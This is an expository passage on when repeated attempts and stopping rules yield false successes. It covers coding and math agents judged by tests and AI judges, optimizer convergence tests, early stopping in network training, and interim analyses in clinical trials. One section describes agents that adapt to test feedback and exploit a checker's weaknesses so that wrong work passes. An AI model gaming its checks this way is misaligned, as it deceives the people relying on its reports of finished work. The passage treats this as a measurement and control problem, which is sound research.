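When attempts are free, another one is worth making if wrong work makes up less than 1/(1 + *h*) of what is accepted on that attempt. This condition produces a peak between zero and infinity only if tasks vary in difficulty. If every task were equally hard, the share of wrong work would be the same on every attempt, so the best limit would be either zero or infinity.

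In the previous section's small model, which uses numbers from Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong share is 16% among programs accepted on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. With *h* = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the best limit is two attempts. With *h* = 2 or 4 the best limit is one attempt, and with *h* = 8 it is better not to try. The wrong share levels off at about 63%, so the user should keep going indefinitely only if *h* is below about 0.6.

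The size of the effect varied considerably between real models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which could therefore be allowed many more attempts when a wrong program did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. In their setup, people wrote the tests, which never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a model can reject correct programs, which would prolong the loop and expose it to more wrong programs.

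A weak model can't match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if the strong model's accuracy in one unchecked attempt is above the weak model's ceiling. In the running example, a model that is right 80% of the time on its first try is more accurate than the model that is right 30% of the time, even if the weaker model can retry without limit. Stroebl and colleagues found several weaker models whose ceilings were below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

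### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the usual automatic check compares a model's final answer with a known one, so it can pass a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how this error varies with the number of attempts needed. They were studying how to choose solutions for training a model, where faulty reasoning matters even if the answer is right. They had Qwen3-8B generate up to eight solutions to each problem and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

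| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to the mathematicians | Wrong, according to two AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28% | 12% and 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% and 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% and 13% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. The first group also leaves out the easiest problems, where both early solutions passed, so 28% isn't the error rate for first attempts in general. Rao and colleagues explain the trend by the mix of difficulties described above. A long run of failures is evidence that the model rarely gets the problem right, which makes an eventual pass more suspect. The AI judges found the same trend, but the stricter judge's error rates were roughly half the mathematicians' and the other's were about a quarter, so a loop that used either for a second opinion would still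 let many errors through.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions to competition problems step by step. They counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but it skipped essential steps, misused a theorem, made a calculation error or misunderstood the problem. Accuracy generally rose as the models generated more solutions, whether a program or a person marked them, but the gap between the two accuracy figures persisted. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a larger share of the solutions with right answers were faulty on harder problem sets.

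Their results also show a limit on what a better checker could achieve. Researchers often estimate the potential of repeated attempts by counting a problem as solved if any of the *N* answers is right. Many of the extra problems counted this way had only faulty solutions, so even a perfect selector would gain less than the count suggests. Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, so the rates they found may not carry over to current systems.

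A correct number from bad reasoning is a success if the user needs only the number, but a false success if the user needs a proof or wants to apply the same method to another problem.

### Two rates with the same name

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two quantities. One is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 1 − *a*/*s*, or 21% in the running example. The other is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which is *f*, or 10%. When a model improves, one can rise while the other falls.

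Stroebl and colleagues mainly report the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was higher for weaker models on both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Iyengar tried to replicate their finding but measured *f*, which was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The ranking of 17 models by *f* almost matched their ranking by accuracy, and ten models on MBPP showed nearly the same pattern.

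These results are compatible. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of programs right, a strong one gets 90% right, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of *f*, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its "done" is still more trustworthy. The strong model's *f* is probably higher because a weak model's wrong programs are often plainly broken, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases.

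This matters when someone upgrades an agent and keeps the old checker. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the running example would lift the ceiling from 79% to 93% if *f* stayed at 0.1. If *f* rose to 0.3 at the same time, the ceiling would be only 82%. Someone using an estimate of *f* from the old model would miss most of that loss.

Iyengar found that adjusting a checker's threshold can keep it from accepting more wrong answers from a larger model than from a smaller one. He tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on incorrect MATH-500 answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite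 that only passes or fails, because it has no threshold.

### Errors that recur

A checker's errors often cluster on particular tasks, although the discussion so far has assumed that a checker that accepts 10% of wrong work does so at random. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but accepted a large share of the wrong programs for a few problems. Stroebl and colleagues likewise traced much of the effect they reported to tasks with poor tests.

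Repeated attempts add fewer false successes when the suite's misses are clustered on a few tasks. The previous section described a suite with an average *f* of 0.1 that caught every wrong attempt on nine tasks in ten and missed every one on the tenth. A single attempt with that suite ends in a false success on 7% of tasks, as before. An unlimited loop raises this to only 7.2%, compared with 21% when *f* is 0.1 on every task, because the tasks where the suite fails produce their false successes almost immediately. If tasks are equally hard, a loop produces the most false successes for a given average *f* when *f* is the same on every task.

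Checking each answer several times and taking a majority vote can reduce random errors. If three judges each had the example's error rates and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would accept 97.2% of correct attempts and 2.8% of wrong ones, raising the ceiling from 79% to 94%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rechecking the same answer from drawing new answers, which is a way of searching. It also points out that repeated agreement by a model judge doesn't by itself justify trusting that judge.

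Model judges are far from independent. A third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of Iyengar's eight judges. A majority vote will nearly always accept those answers, even though a single judge would sometimes have rejected them.

Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the chances that one judge accepts a correct and a wrong answer, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ the chances that a majority of *k* judges does. Iyengar proves that more judges lower the precision ceiling exactly when

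*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁

More judging hurts if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In Iyengar's worked example, 60% of wrong answers are convincing and pass a judge 75% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts all the convincing ones, or 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel also accepts 90% of them. With *p* = 0.4, the ceiling then falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

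A higher *F* doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling. If each judge accepted any given correct answer 60% of the time, a large panel would accept all the correct answers, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% even though the panel would also accept more wrong answers.

With real judges, the condition held in some cases and not in others. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised wrong acceptances by about 5% and correct ones by about 3%. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of tasks, but the average ceiling hardly moved and measured success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the money spent on extra calls was mostly wasted. On GPQA, the extra calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised correct ones by 7%, which added 4.8 points of success when the agent had 64 attempts.

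Other measurements confirm that judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges under the usual formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel, even with access to the correct answers. Choosing better judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem either, since Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. Paying for more judges can therefore add much less evidence than their number suggests.

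### Agents that adapt to the checker

Iyengar's formula also assumes that attempts at a given task are independent. An agent that revises its work after reading the test results breaks that assumption. The feedback can raise *p*, as intended, but it can also raise *f*. Hegazy and colleagues warn that a generator that adapts to past verdicts can find the checker's weaknesses. A checker that is reliable on isolated answers may then accumulate false acceptances as the agent keeps using it.

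Suppose *f* starts at 0.1 in the running example and rises by 0.05 with each attempt, while *p* and *t* stay the same. An unlimited loop then ends in a false success on about 30% of tasks instead of 21%. If the feedback also helps the agent find correct solutions, the rate could fall below 21%. The outcome depends on whether the work improves faster than its ability to pass the checker.

Measuring *f* on unrelated answers can't settle this. Hegazy and colleagues instead use complete past runs, in which the agent's later attempts already reflect the feedback on earlier ones, and a slower check has labelled every attempt as correct or wrong. For a loop that delivers one result, they control the probability that the first accepted attempt is wrong. They tested the approach on protein design, using a fast structure predictor as the checker and the slower AlphaFold 3 to provide the labels.

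## When numerical optimization and model training stop too soon

Unlike an agent, a numerical optimizer usually has no checker to examine its work. An optimizer searches for the input that makes some quantity, the objective, as small as possible, such as the cost of a delivery route or the mismatch between a formula and a set of measurements. Nobody knows the smallest value beforehand, so the program can't compare its result with a correct answer. Instead, it measures its own progress and stops when it has almost stopped improving. Engineers who train neural networks use a similar rule. In both fields, the rule assumes that a search that has stopped improving has reached its goal, but the search can also stall on a plateau, take steps that are too short, or break down.

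### Four convergence tests

Most solvers use some mix of four stopping tests. Each test has a tolerance, which MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, defines as a threshold that stops the iterations once the solver crosses it.

| Test | What the solver measures | What a small value leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small gradient | The slope of the objective at the current point | Whether the point is a minimum or just a flat place |
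| Small step | The distance between the last two points | How far away the minimum is |
| Small change | The difference in the objective between the last two points | How much further the objective could fall |
| Small residual | How nearly the current point satisfies a set of equations | How far the point is from the solution |

The objective 1 − exp(−*x*²/2) has its minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and rises towards 1 on both sides. Its slope is *x* exp(−*x*²/2), which at *x* = 6 is about 0.00000009. That is well below a typical tolerance of 0.000001, so the gradient test passes, even though the objective there is 0.99999998, close to its upper limit of 1.

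Adding tests for a small step and a small change in the objective doesn't help, because both depend on the same slope as the first test, much as AI judges can share the same blind spot. Gradient descent moves downhill by the slope times a step size. With a step size of 1, it would move 0.00000009 from *x* = 6 and lower the objective by less than 0.00000000000001, so both added tests pass too. The stop is premature, because gradient descent would reach the minimum after about 1.9 million more steps. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, would move away from the minimum, to 6.17, because the curve is concave at *x* = 6.

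The gradient test also depends on units. Multiplying this objective by a billion doesn't move the minimum, but it raises the slope at *x* = 6 to 91, so that point no longer passes the test. MathWorks' *first order optimality measure* explains that some solvers avoid this by comparing the slope with its value at the starting point. A solver that starts at *x* = 6 would then continue, but one that starts at *x* = 1, where the slope is 0.61, and overshoots to *x* = −6 on its first step would still stop there.

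A small step can wrongly suggest convergence even without a plateau. Suppose an optimizer minimizes the distance from zero, |*x*|, starting at *x* = 20, and its *k*th step has length 1/*k*. Shrinking steps like these are a standard choice when the slope is noisy. After 1,000 steps the optimizer has moved only 7.5, and a step tolerance of 0.001 ends the run at *x* = 12.5. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the optimizer would eventually reach zero, but only after about 270 million steps. A gradient test would have prevented this stop, since the slope stays at 1 until *x* reaches zero.

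Small steps are better evidence of convergence when they shrink by a constant factor, but the remaining distance depends on that factor. It equals the length of the last step if each step is half as long as the one before, and 99 times that length if each step is 99% as long.

Similarly, a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error. The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001 have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The candidate *x* = 2, *y* = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, but both its values are off by 1. The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so points far apart can almost satisfy both. Mathematicians call such a system ill-conditioned. The relative error can be at most the system's condition number times the relative residual. Here the condition number is about 40,000 and the relative residual is about 0.000035, so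 the relative error could be as large as about 1.4, and it is actually 1.

Stricter tolerances don't always help. MathWorks warns that a solver with very small tolerances can fail to detect convergence and continue with "futile iterations". *About Optimality Tolerances*, part of the manual for COMSOL's simulation program, advises against a tolerance below the square root of the precision with which the model calculates its objective. If that precision is ten digits, the arithmetic isn't precise enough to meet a tolerance much below 0.00001. The solver then reports a false failure at the best point it can find.

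### Return codes for a stalled search

Some solvers report a stall separately from success. The return codes of nlminb, an optimization routine in the statistics language R, include "relative convergence", "false convergence" and "iteration limit reached without convergence". False convergence means that the steps have become tiny but no test for a minimum has passed. The usual causes are a mistake in the gradient, a jump in the objective, or a tolerance that is too strict for the arithmetic. According to the R Project's *nlminb* manual page, this check has its own tolerance, 2.2e-14 by default.

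MathWorks likewise separates "local minimum found" from "local minimum possible", and suggests rerunning the solver from its final point when the message is "possible". In the example in *when the solver might have succeeded*, the first run ended with an optimality measure of 0.0000040. A second run from that final point reduced it to 0.00000076, and the message changed to "found". The two solutions were virtually identical, which confirmed that the first run had stopped in the right place.

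A return code can be wrong too. One test in R's nlminb optimizer reports convergence when the objective is almost exactly zero. Ravi Varadhan quoted the original manual in *Not nice behaviour of nlminb*, a thread on an R mailing list. The manual limits this test to problems where zero means a perfect fit. On the objective *x*² − 1, a solver using the test would report success if it landed on *x* = 1, where the value is 0, although the minimum is −1. R now leaves the test off by default.

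### Nelder and Mead's shrinking triangle

In 1965, John Nelder and Roger Mead published a method for minimizing an objective without calculating slopes. *Convergence of the Nelder-Mead method* reports more than 31,000 citations of their paper. With two variables, the method keeps a triangle of points and compares the objective at the corners. It reflects the worst corner through the midpoint of the opposite side. If the new point is even worse, it tries moving the original corner halfway towards that midpoint. The triangle contracts near a minimum, so programs usually stop when it is small and the values at its corners are nearly equal.

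In *Convergence of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method to a Nonstationary Point*, McKinnon (1998) constructed bowl-shaped objectives on which the method's triangle contracts to a point that is not the minimum. One of them is 6*x*² + *y* + *y*² where *x* is positive and 360*x*² + *y* + *y*² where *x* is negative. Its minimum is −0.25, at (0, −0.5).

The triangle starts with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.843, −0.593), where the objective is 0, 8 and about 4. Reflecting the worst corner, (1, 1), gives a point on the steep side with a value of 9.8, so the method contracts and moves that corner to (0.711, 0.352), where the value is 3.5. Every later round repeats this pattern, so the corner at (0, 0) never moves and the other two close in on it. After 54 rounds, all three lie within 0.0001 of each other and their values differ by less than 0.0000001, so both tests pass at ordinary tolerances. But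 the objective at (0, 0) is still 0.25 above its minimum and has a slope of 1. The triangle has flattened into a line at right angles to the downhill direction, so the method no longer explores that direction.

*Convergence of the Nelder-Mead method* recounts a 1998 proof by Lagarias and colleagues that, for strictly convex objectives of two variables, the triangle always shrinks to zero size and the objective's values at its corners always converge. Both tests therefore eventually pass, whether or not the method has found the minimum. In the notation used for agents, *t* and *f* are both 1, so the signal contains no information about whether the method has succeeded.

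The failure McKinnon found depends on a precise setup. Moving the fixed corner slightly sideways prevents it, and it can't occur on objectives with more than three continuous derivatives. However, McKinnon cites tests by Virginia Torczon and John Dennis in which the method frequently failed on smooth functions with as few as eight variables. *Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method* (2025) still describes the method's practical performance as usually good.

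Several changes make a premature stop less likely. Paul Tseng's variant requires each accepted move to lower the objective by a sufficient amount and keeps the triangle from flattening, which is enough to escape McKinnon's trap. When the search stalls, the program in *Multidimensional derivative-free optimization. A case study on minimization of Hartree-Fock-Roothaan energy functionals* (2025) builds a new, smaller triangle around the best point and searches again. Even with restarts, the method can fail to converge. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), a survey, notes that C. T. Kelley, who proposed one such restart rule, also gave an example of this failure.

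### Bounds on the remaining error

Some optimizers can calculate a certificate, which proves that the current result is within a certain distance of the best possible one. For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, the usual certificate is the duality gap. Each minimization problem has a corresponding maximization problem, called its dual, and every value the dual reaches is a lower bound on the minimum. The gap is the current objective value minus the best lower bound found so far.

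Suppose the problem is to minimize *x*² subject to *x* ≥ 1, and the solver has reached *x* = 1.1, where the objective is 1.21. Choose any *λ* ≥ 0. Since *λ*(1 − *x*) is never positive when *x* ≥ 1,

*x*² ≥ *x*² + *λ*(1 − *x*) ≥ *λ* − *λ*²/4

where the last expression is the smallest value the middle one can take for any *x*. With *λ* = 1.8, this lower bound is 0.99. The solver therefore knows that it is at most 0.22 above the minimum without knowing the minimum itself. (The minimum is 1, so the true excess is 0.21.)

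If a rule stops only when the gap is below a tolerance, the remaining possible improvement is no larger than that tolerance, apart from rounding errors. Its *f* is 0, so its precision isn't capped below 100%. On nonconvex problems, the gap may stay above the tolerance even at the true minimum, in which case the rule produces false failures.

The gradient can also certify a result if enough is known about the objective. If the curvature is at least some positive *m* everywhere, the objective is at most (slope)²/(2*m*) above its minimum. For *x*²/2, where *m* is 1, a slope of 0.00000009 guarantees that the objective is less than 0.00000000000001 above its minimum. The same slope on 1 − exp(−*x*²/2) left the objective almost 1 above its minimum, because that curve flattens out and no positive *m* exists.

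### How many restarts are enough

Even a true local minimum may not be the lowest one. The commercial solver Knitro's stopping tests, described in Artelys' *Termination criteria*, establish only local optimality. The common protection is multistart, which runs a search from many random points and keeps the best result. Keeping the best result works better here than it does for a coding agent, because an optimizer can rank its results exactly by their objective values.

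If one starting point in a hundred leads to the global minimum, about 300 random starts will find it with 95% probability. *Greedy sign-based box splitting* (2026) gives the general formula for the number of starts, ln(1/*δ*)/*π*, where *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure and *π* is the share of starting points that succeed, which in practice nobody knows beforehand. That share shrinks exponentially as variables are added. If the successful starting points cover a tenth of the range in each of six variables, a 95% chance of finding the minimum takes about 3 million starts.

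Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (1987), use the search results to decide when to stop. Their method begins by treating every possible number of minima as equally likely, and every way of dividing the starting points among them as equally likely too. If *n* searches have found *w* different minima, the expected total number is

*w*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *w* − 2)

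The simplest rule stops when this estimate rounds to *w*. If 10 searches have found three minima, the estimate is 5.4 and the search continues. If 30 searches have found only three, the estimate is 3.48 and the search stops. The rule requires more than 92 searches to stop with six minima, and more than 20,000 to stop with a hundred. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) criticizes rules of this type as inefficient for that reason.

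Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derive rules that take costs into account. After *n* searches have found *w* minima, the chance that the next search finds a new one is *w*(*w* + 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)). For three minima, this falls from 13% after 10 searches to 1.4% after 30. One rule continues as long as this chance, multiplied by the loss from missing a minimum, exceeds the cost of another search. This comparison is a one-step estimate of whether the continuation value is positive. If three minima have been found and the loss from missing one equals the cost of 100 searches, the rule stops after 36 searches.

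On a standard test function with ten minima, three of Boender and Rinnooy Kan's four rules stopped before finding the last minimum. The fourth, which applied a fixed penalty if any minimum was missed, found it but then ran twice as long as necessary. They conclude that no single rule is best and that users should state their costs explicitly.

The starting assumptions can also be wrong. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) applied the simplest rule to atoms lodged between the regular sites of a crystal. The rule requires 92 searches when there are six minima, as there were here, but a third of the trials would have missed at least one after that many. If they all missed the same minimum, only about 1.2% of starting points would lead to it, much less than an even share of one in six.

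de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, compared rules that stop too early and too late on 34 real data sets. The k-means++ algorithm sorts data into clusters, and users normally run it 10, 20 or 100 times without a reason for the number. De Amorim's rule starts from the fact that the runs are independent and interchangeable, so the chance that run *r* beats all the earlier ones is at most 1/*r*. It combines this with two estimates based on how often results recur, and stops when the smallest of the three falls below half the user's tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, it stops after 40 runs at the latest.

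| Rule, at a tolerance of 5% | Median number of runs | Median gap to the best known result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hart (1998) | 7 | 0.061% |
| de Amorim (2026) | 32 | 0.002% |
| Corominas (2023) | 299 | About 0 |
| Ohsaki and Yamakawa (2018) | 1,000 (the cap) | About 0 |

On 19 of the 34 data sets, Ohsaki and Yamakawa's rule never stopped before the cap in 200 repetitions. The 0.06% loss under Hart's rule is small for most uses of clustering, though De Amorim considers it real. It matters more in research, where a baseline with too few restarts can make a new algorithm look better than it is.

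### Early stopping with patience

Training a neural network is also a form of optimization, but its aim is low error on new examples. The network's weights change over many passes through the training data, called epochs, and the error on that data usually keeps falling. At some point the network may begin to overfit, meaning it learns quirks of the training examples and gets worse on new ones. Early stopping is meant to end training before overfitting does much damage.

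Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) describes the textbook procedure. The engineer sets aside about a third of the data as a validation set, trains on the rest, and measures the validation error every few epochs. Training stops the first time the error rises from one check to the next, and the engineer uses the weights from the earlier check.

Real validation curves are too bumpy for training to stop the first time the error rises. One of Prechelt's curves had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after epoch 45 took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

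A patience rule, as defined in the *early stopping* guide for Deeplearning4j, a Java library, stops training only when the best validation score hasn't improved for *N* consecutive epochs. Suppose the patience is three and the validation errors are 10.0, 9.7, 9.6, 9.65, 9.62 and 9.7. The third epoch has the lowest error, so training stops after the sixth. If the seventh epoch would have reached 9.4, training stopped one epoch too soon. With a patience of four, training would have reached that improvement and the count would have restarted.

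Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs covering 12 problems. One family of rules stopped training after the validation error had risen at several checks in a row, five epochs apart. The table gives training time relative to a rule that stops once the validation error is more than 2% above its best value. The last column compares the test error with that of the best rule in the same run.

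| Rises in a row before stopping | Relative training time | Runs that found the lowest validation error | Average excess test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.77 | 59% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1.57 | 67% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 3.26 | 76% | 1.0% |

The least patient stopping rule stopped too soon in 41% of runs, but the average loss was modest. Prechelt therefore recommends stopping fast unless an improvement of around 4% is worth about four times the training time. That advice relies on the finding that later minima in the curves were never much lower than the first. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most two small hidden layers, and some larger networks behave differently.

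### Epoch-wise double descent

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs, which is about 1.6 million weight updates on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In many experiments they deliberately gave some images a wrong label. The test error of large networks fell, then rose around the point where the network could fit nearly all the training labels, and then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the final error could be lower than the first minimum.

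Their tentative explanation is that when a network can only just fit every label, there is essentially one way to do so, and fitting the wrong labels distorts everything else. With more capacity or more training, there are many ways to fit the labels, and training can find one that memorizes the wrong labels but still classifies new images well.

A patience rule ends the run during the rise in error. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) points out that a rule with the usual patience of a few epochs will probably catch only the first descent. But longer patience isn't always better. Nakkiran and colleagues found that medium-sized networks, which can barely fit the training data, had a single minimum in error and did better if stopped early. The smallest networks improved throughout. The right rule can therefore depend on network size, even on the same data.

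Epoch-wise double descent may be uncommon in ordinary training. In the summary of their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues list it only in settings with added label errors. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) also studies it with 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Real data sets contain mislabelled examples, but these experiments don't establish how often a second descent would justify the extra training on typical data.

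Changing the training can also make the stopping signal more reliable. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2021) attributes the double descent to different parts of a network learning at different speeds, so that each part starts to overfit at its own point. Adjusting the step sizes for these parts can reduce the effect, which significantly improves the results of early stopping.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a much longer delay. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders. The network saw half of the possible equations and had to predict the answers to the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only at around 1 million. Power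 and colleagues named this late jump grokking.

The validation loss, which patience rules commonly monitor, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. A rule would have needed a patience of about 100,000 steps to avoid stopping the run during that rise, a thousand times as long as the run had lasted when the rise began.

Waiting that long would often have been pointless. For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorized its examples but never learned the pattern within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the equations to train on. At step 50,000, the accuracy curves of a network that will eventually generalize and one that won't can look the same, with perfect training accuracy and near-random validation accuracy, so a patience rule that uses only those curves can't distinguish them.

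The million-step delay also comes from a run that Power and colleagues designed to show how late generalization can begin. The run used no weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero. In a related task, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes. Networks also generalized sooner with more data. When the training set contained 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the validation curve followed the training curve more closely.

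Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can easily fit the training data, but networks do well on new data only when the size of their weights is within a narrower range. With this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like those of Power and colleagues. Grokking therefore isn't confined to arithmetic. An engineer who suspects it often has better options than waiting, such as adding data or controlling the size of the weights.

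### Resuming from a checkpoint

A patience rule's signal means "no further gain", whereas an agent's completion signal means "the task is done". When the patience rule is wrong, the engineer still has a validation score that gives a fair idea of how well the model works, though it is slightly optimistic because it is the best of many noisy scores. If the score is poor, the engineer can decide not to use the model. The loss is then mostly the continuation value, without the harm *h* of delivering wrong work as finished. The solver that returns *x* = 2, *y* = 0 for the nearly parallel equations is closer to an agent's false success, because a user may take those numbers for the solution.

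Training programs usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, and keep the one with the best validation score. Prechelt's rules need only one spare copy. If training runs too long, the engineer restores that copy and has wasted only computation. Restoring a checkpoint can't fix a stop that came too early, because the better weights that later training would have produced don't exist yet.

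Often, though, the engineer can resume training. If the program saved the optimizer's internal state along with the weights, training can continue almost as if it had never stopped, and the main harm is the delay. In the modular division run, the most recent checkpoint is the useful one. The lowest early validation loss came at about step 100, so resuming from that checkpoint after 90,000 steps would mean repeating nearly all the work. Resuming is harder if the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, has already shrunk to almost zero on a fixed schedule, and it requires someone to suspect that the run ended too soon.

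In most runs there is little reason to wait for a late improvement. The computation needed to take the modular division network from step 1,000 to step 1 million could train about a thousand such networks for 1,000 steps each, with different data, settings or designs. Waiting makes sense only if its expected benefit is greater than that of those alternatives. When data is plentiful, the case for stopping early is more that it saves computation than that it improves accuracy. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) showed mathematically that, for networks capable of representing the true pattern, stopping at the ideal moment reduces error only slightly once the data set is very large.

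An engineer with many similar training runs can let one or two continue far past the usual stopping point. If the validation error falls again, the other runs need to be allowed more epochs without improvement before they stop. If it doesn't, the extra compute is small when averaged over all the runs.

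## Clinical trials stopped early for apparent benefit

A clinical trial is much harder to resume than a training run. A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control, such as a placebo, and compares the two groups. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee examines the results at planned points, called interim analyses or looks. If the treatment seems to work, the committee can recommend stopping the trial, and doctors often then offer the treatment to the control group. Once they do, no untreated group remains for comparison, so researchers can't collect the missing data later.

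When a trial is stopped early for benefit, the treatment may not work at all, or it may work less well than the trial suggests. Statisticians have good methods for limiting the first error, but they disagree about how serious the second is.

### Repeated looks at the same data

Most trials use a 5% significance level, so a treatment with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference. The usual test divides the difference between the groups by its standard error. If the result, called *z*, is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant.

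That 5% applies to a single test. A researcher who tests after every batch of patients and stops at the first significant result gives a useless treatment several chances to look effective. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much this raises the false positive rate in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). The table gives their figures for evenly spaced tests, alongside the rate for the same number of independent tests.

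| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive | Chance if the tests were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |

About half of these errors would make the new treatment look harmful, so the chance of a false benefit is about half the figure in the middle column. The error rate grows more slowly than it would with unrelated tests because each look includes all the earlier patients. An agent's fresh attempts are closer to the right-hand column. The error rate in trials still keeps growing, and with no limit on the number of looks, a useless treatment is certain to reach significance eventually.

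A stricter significance level at each look solves the problem. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson showed that a level of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall error rate back to 5%. He also insisted that the trial's protocol state the number and timing of the looks beforehand, because otherwise a researcher with a nearly significant result could always add another look.

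### Pocock, O'Brien and Fleming

In a group-sequential design, researchers analyse the data after each of a fixed number of patient groups. They choose a threshold for each of these looks, and the thresholds together form the boundary. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* points out that dividing the overall 5% significance level by the number of looks is safe but too strict, because the looks share data. With five looks, this gives a level of 1% each, when about 1.6% is strict enough.

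In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using that constant level at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very strict and relaxes as the data come in. Both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The *p*-value in brackets is the chance that a useless treatment would produce a difference at least that large in a single test.

| Look | Data collected | Pocock: *z* needed | O'Brien–Fleming: *z* needed |
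| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

A *z* of 3 at the first look would stop a trial under Pocock's boundary but not under O'Brien and Fleming's. At the last look, a *z* of 2.2 would count as a success only under O'Brien and Fleming's.

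The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look *k* of five is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which requires about the same difference in deaths at every look. If success at the end of the trial requires about 50 fewer deaths in the treatment group than in the control group, stopping at the first look also requires about 50 fewer, with only a fifth of the patients. The result would then still be on the threshold at the end if the other four-fifths showed no difference. Earlier stops need stronger evidence because more of the data that could overturn them are still to come.

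Pocock's boundary stops a trial sooner on average when a treatment works very well, but it requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with five analyses, investigators must plan for about 23% more patients than with a single analysis. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires only about 3% more.

### Alpha spending

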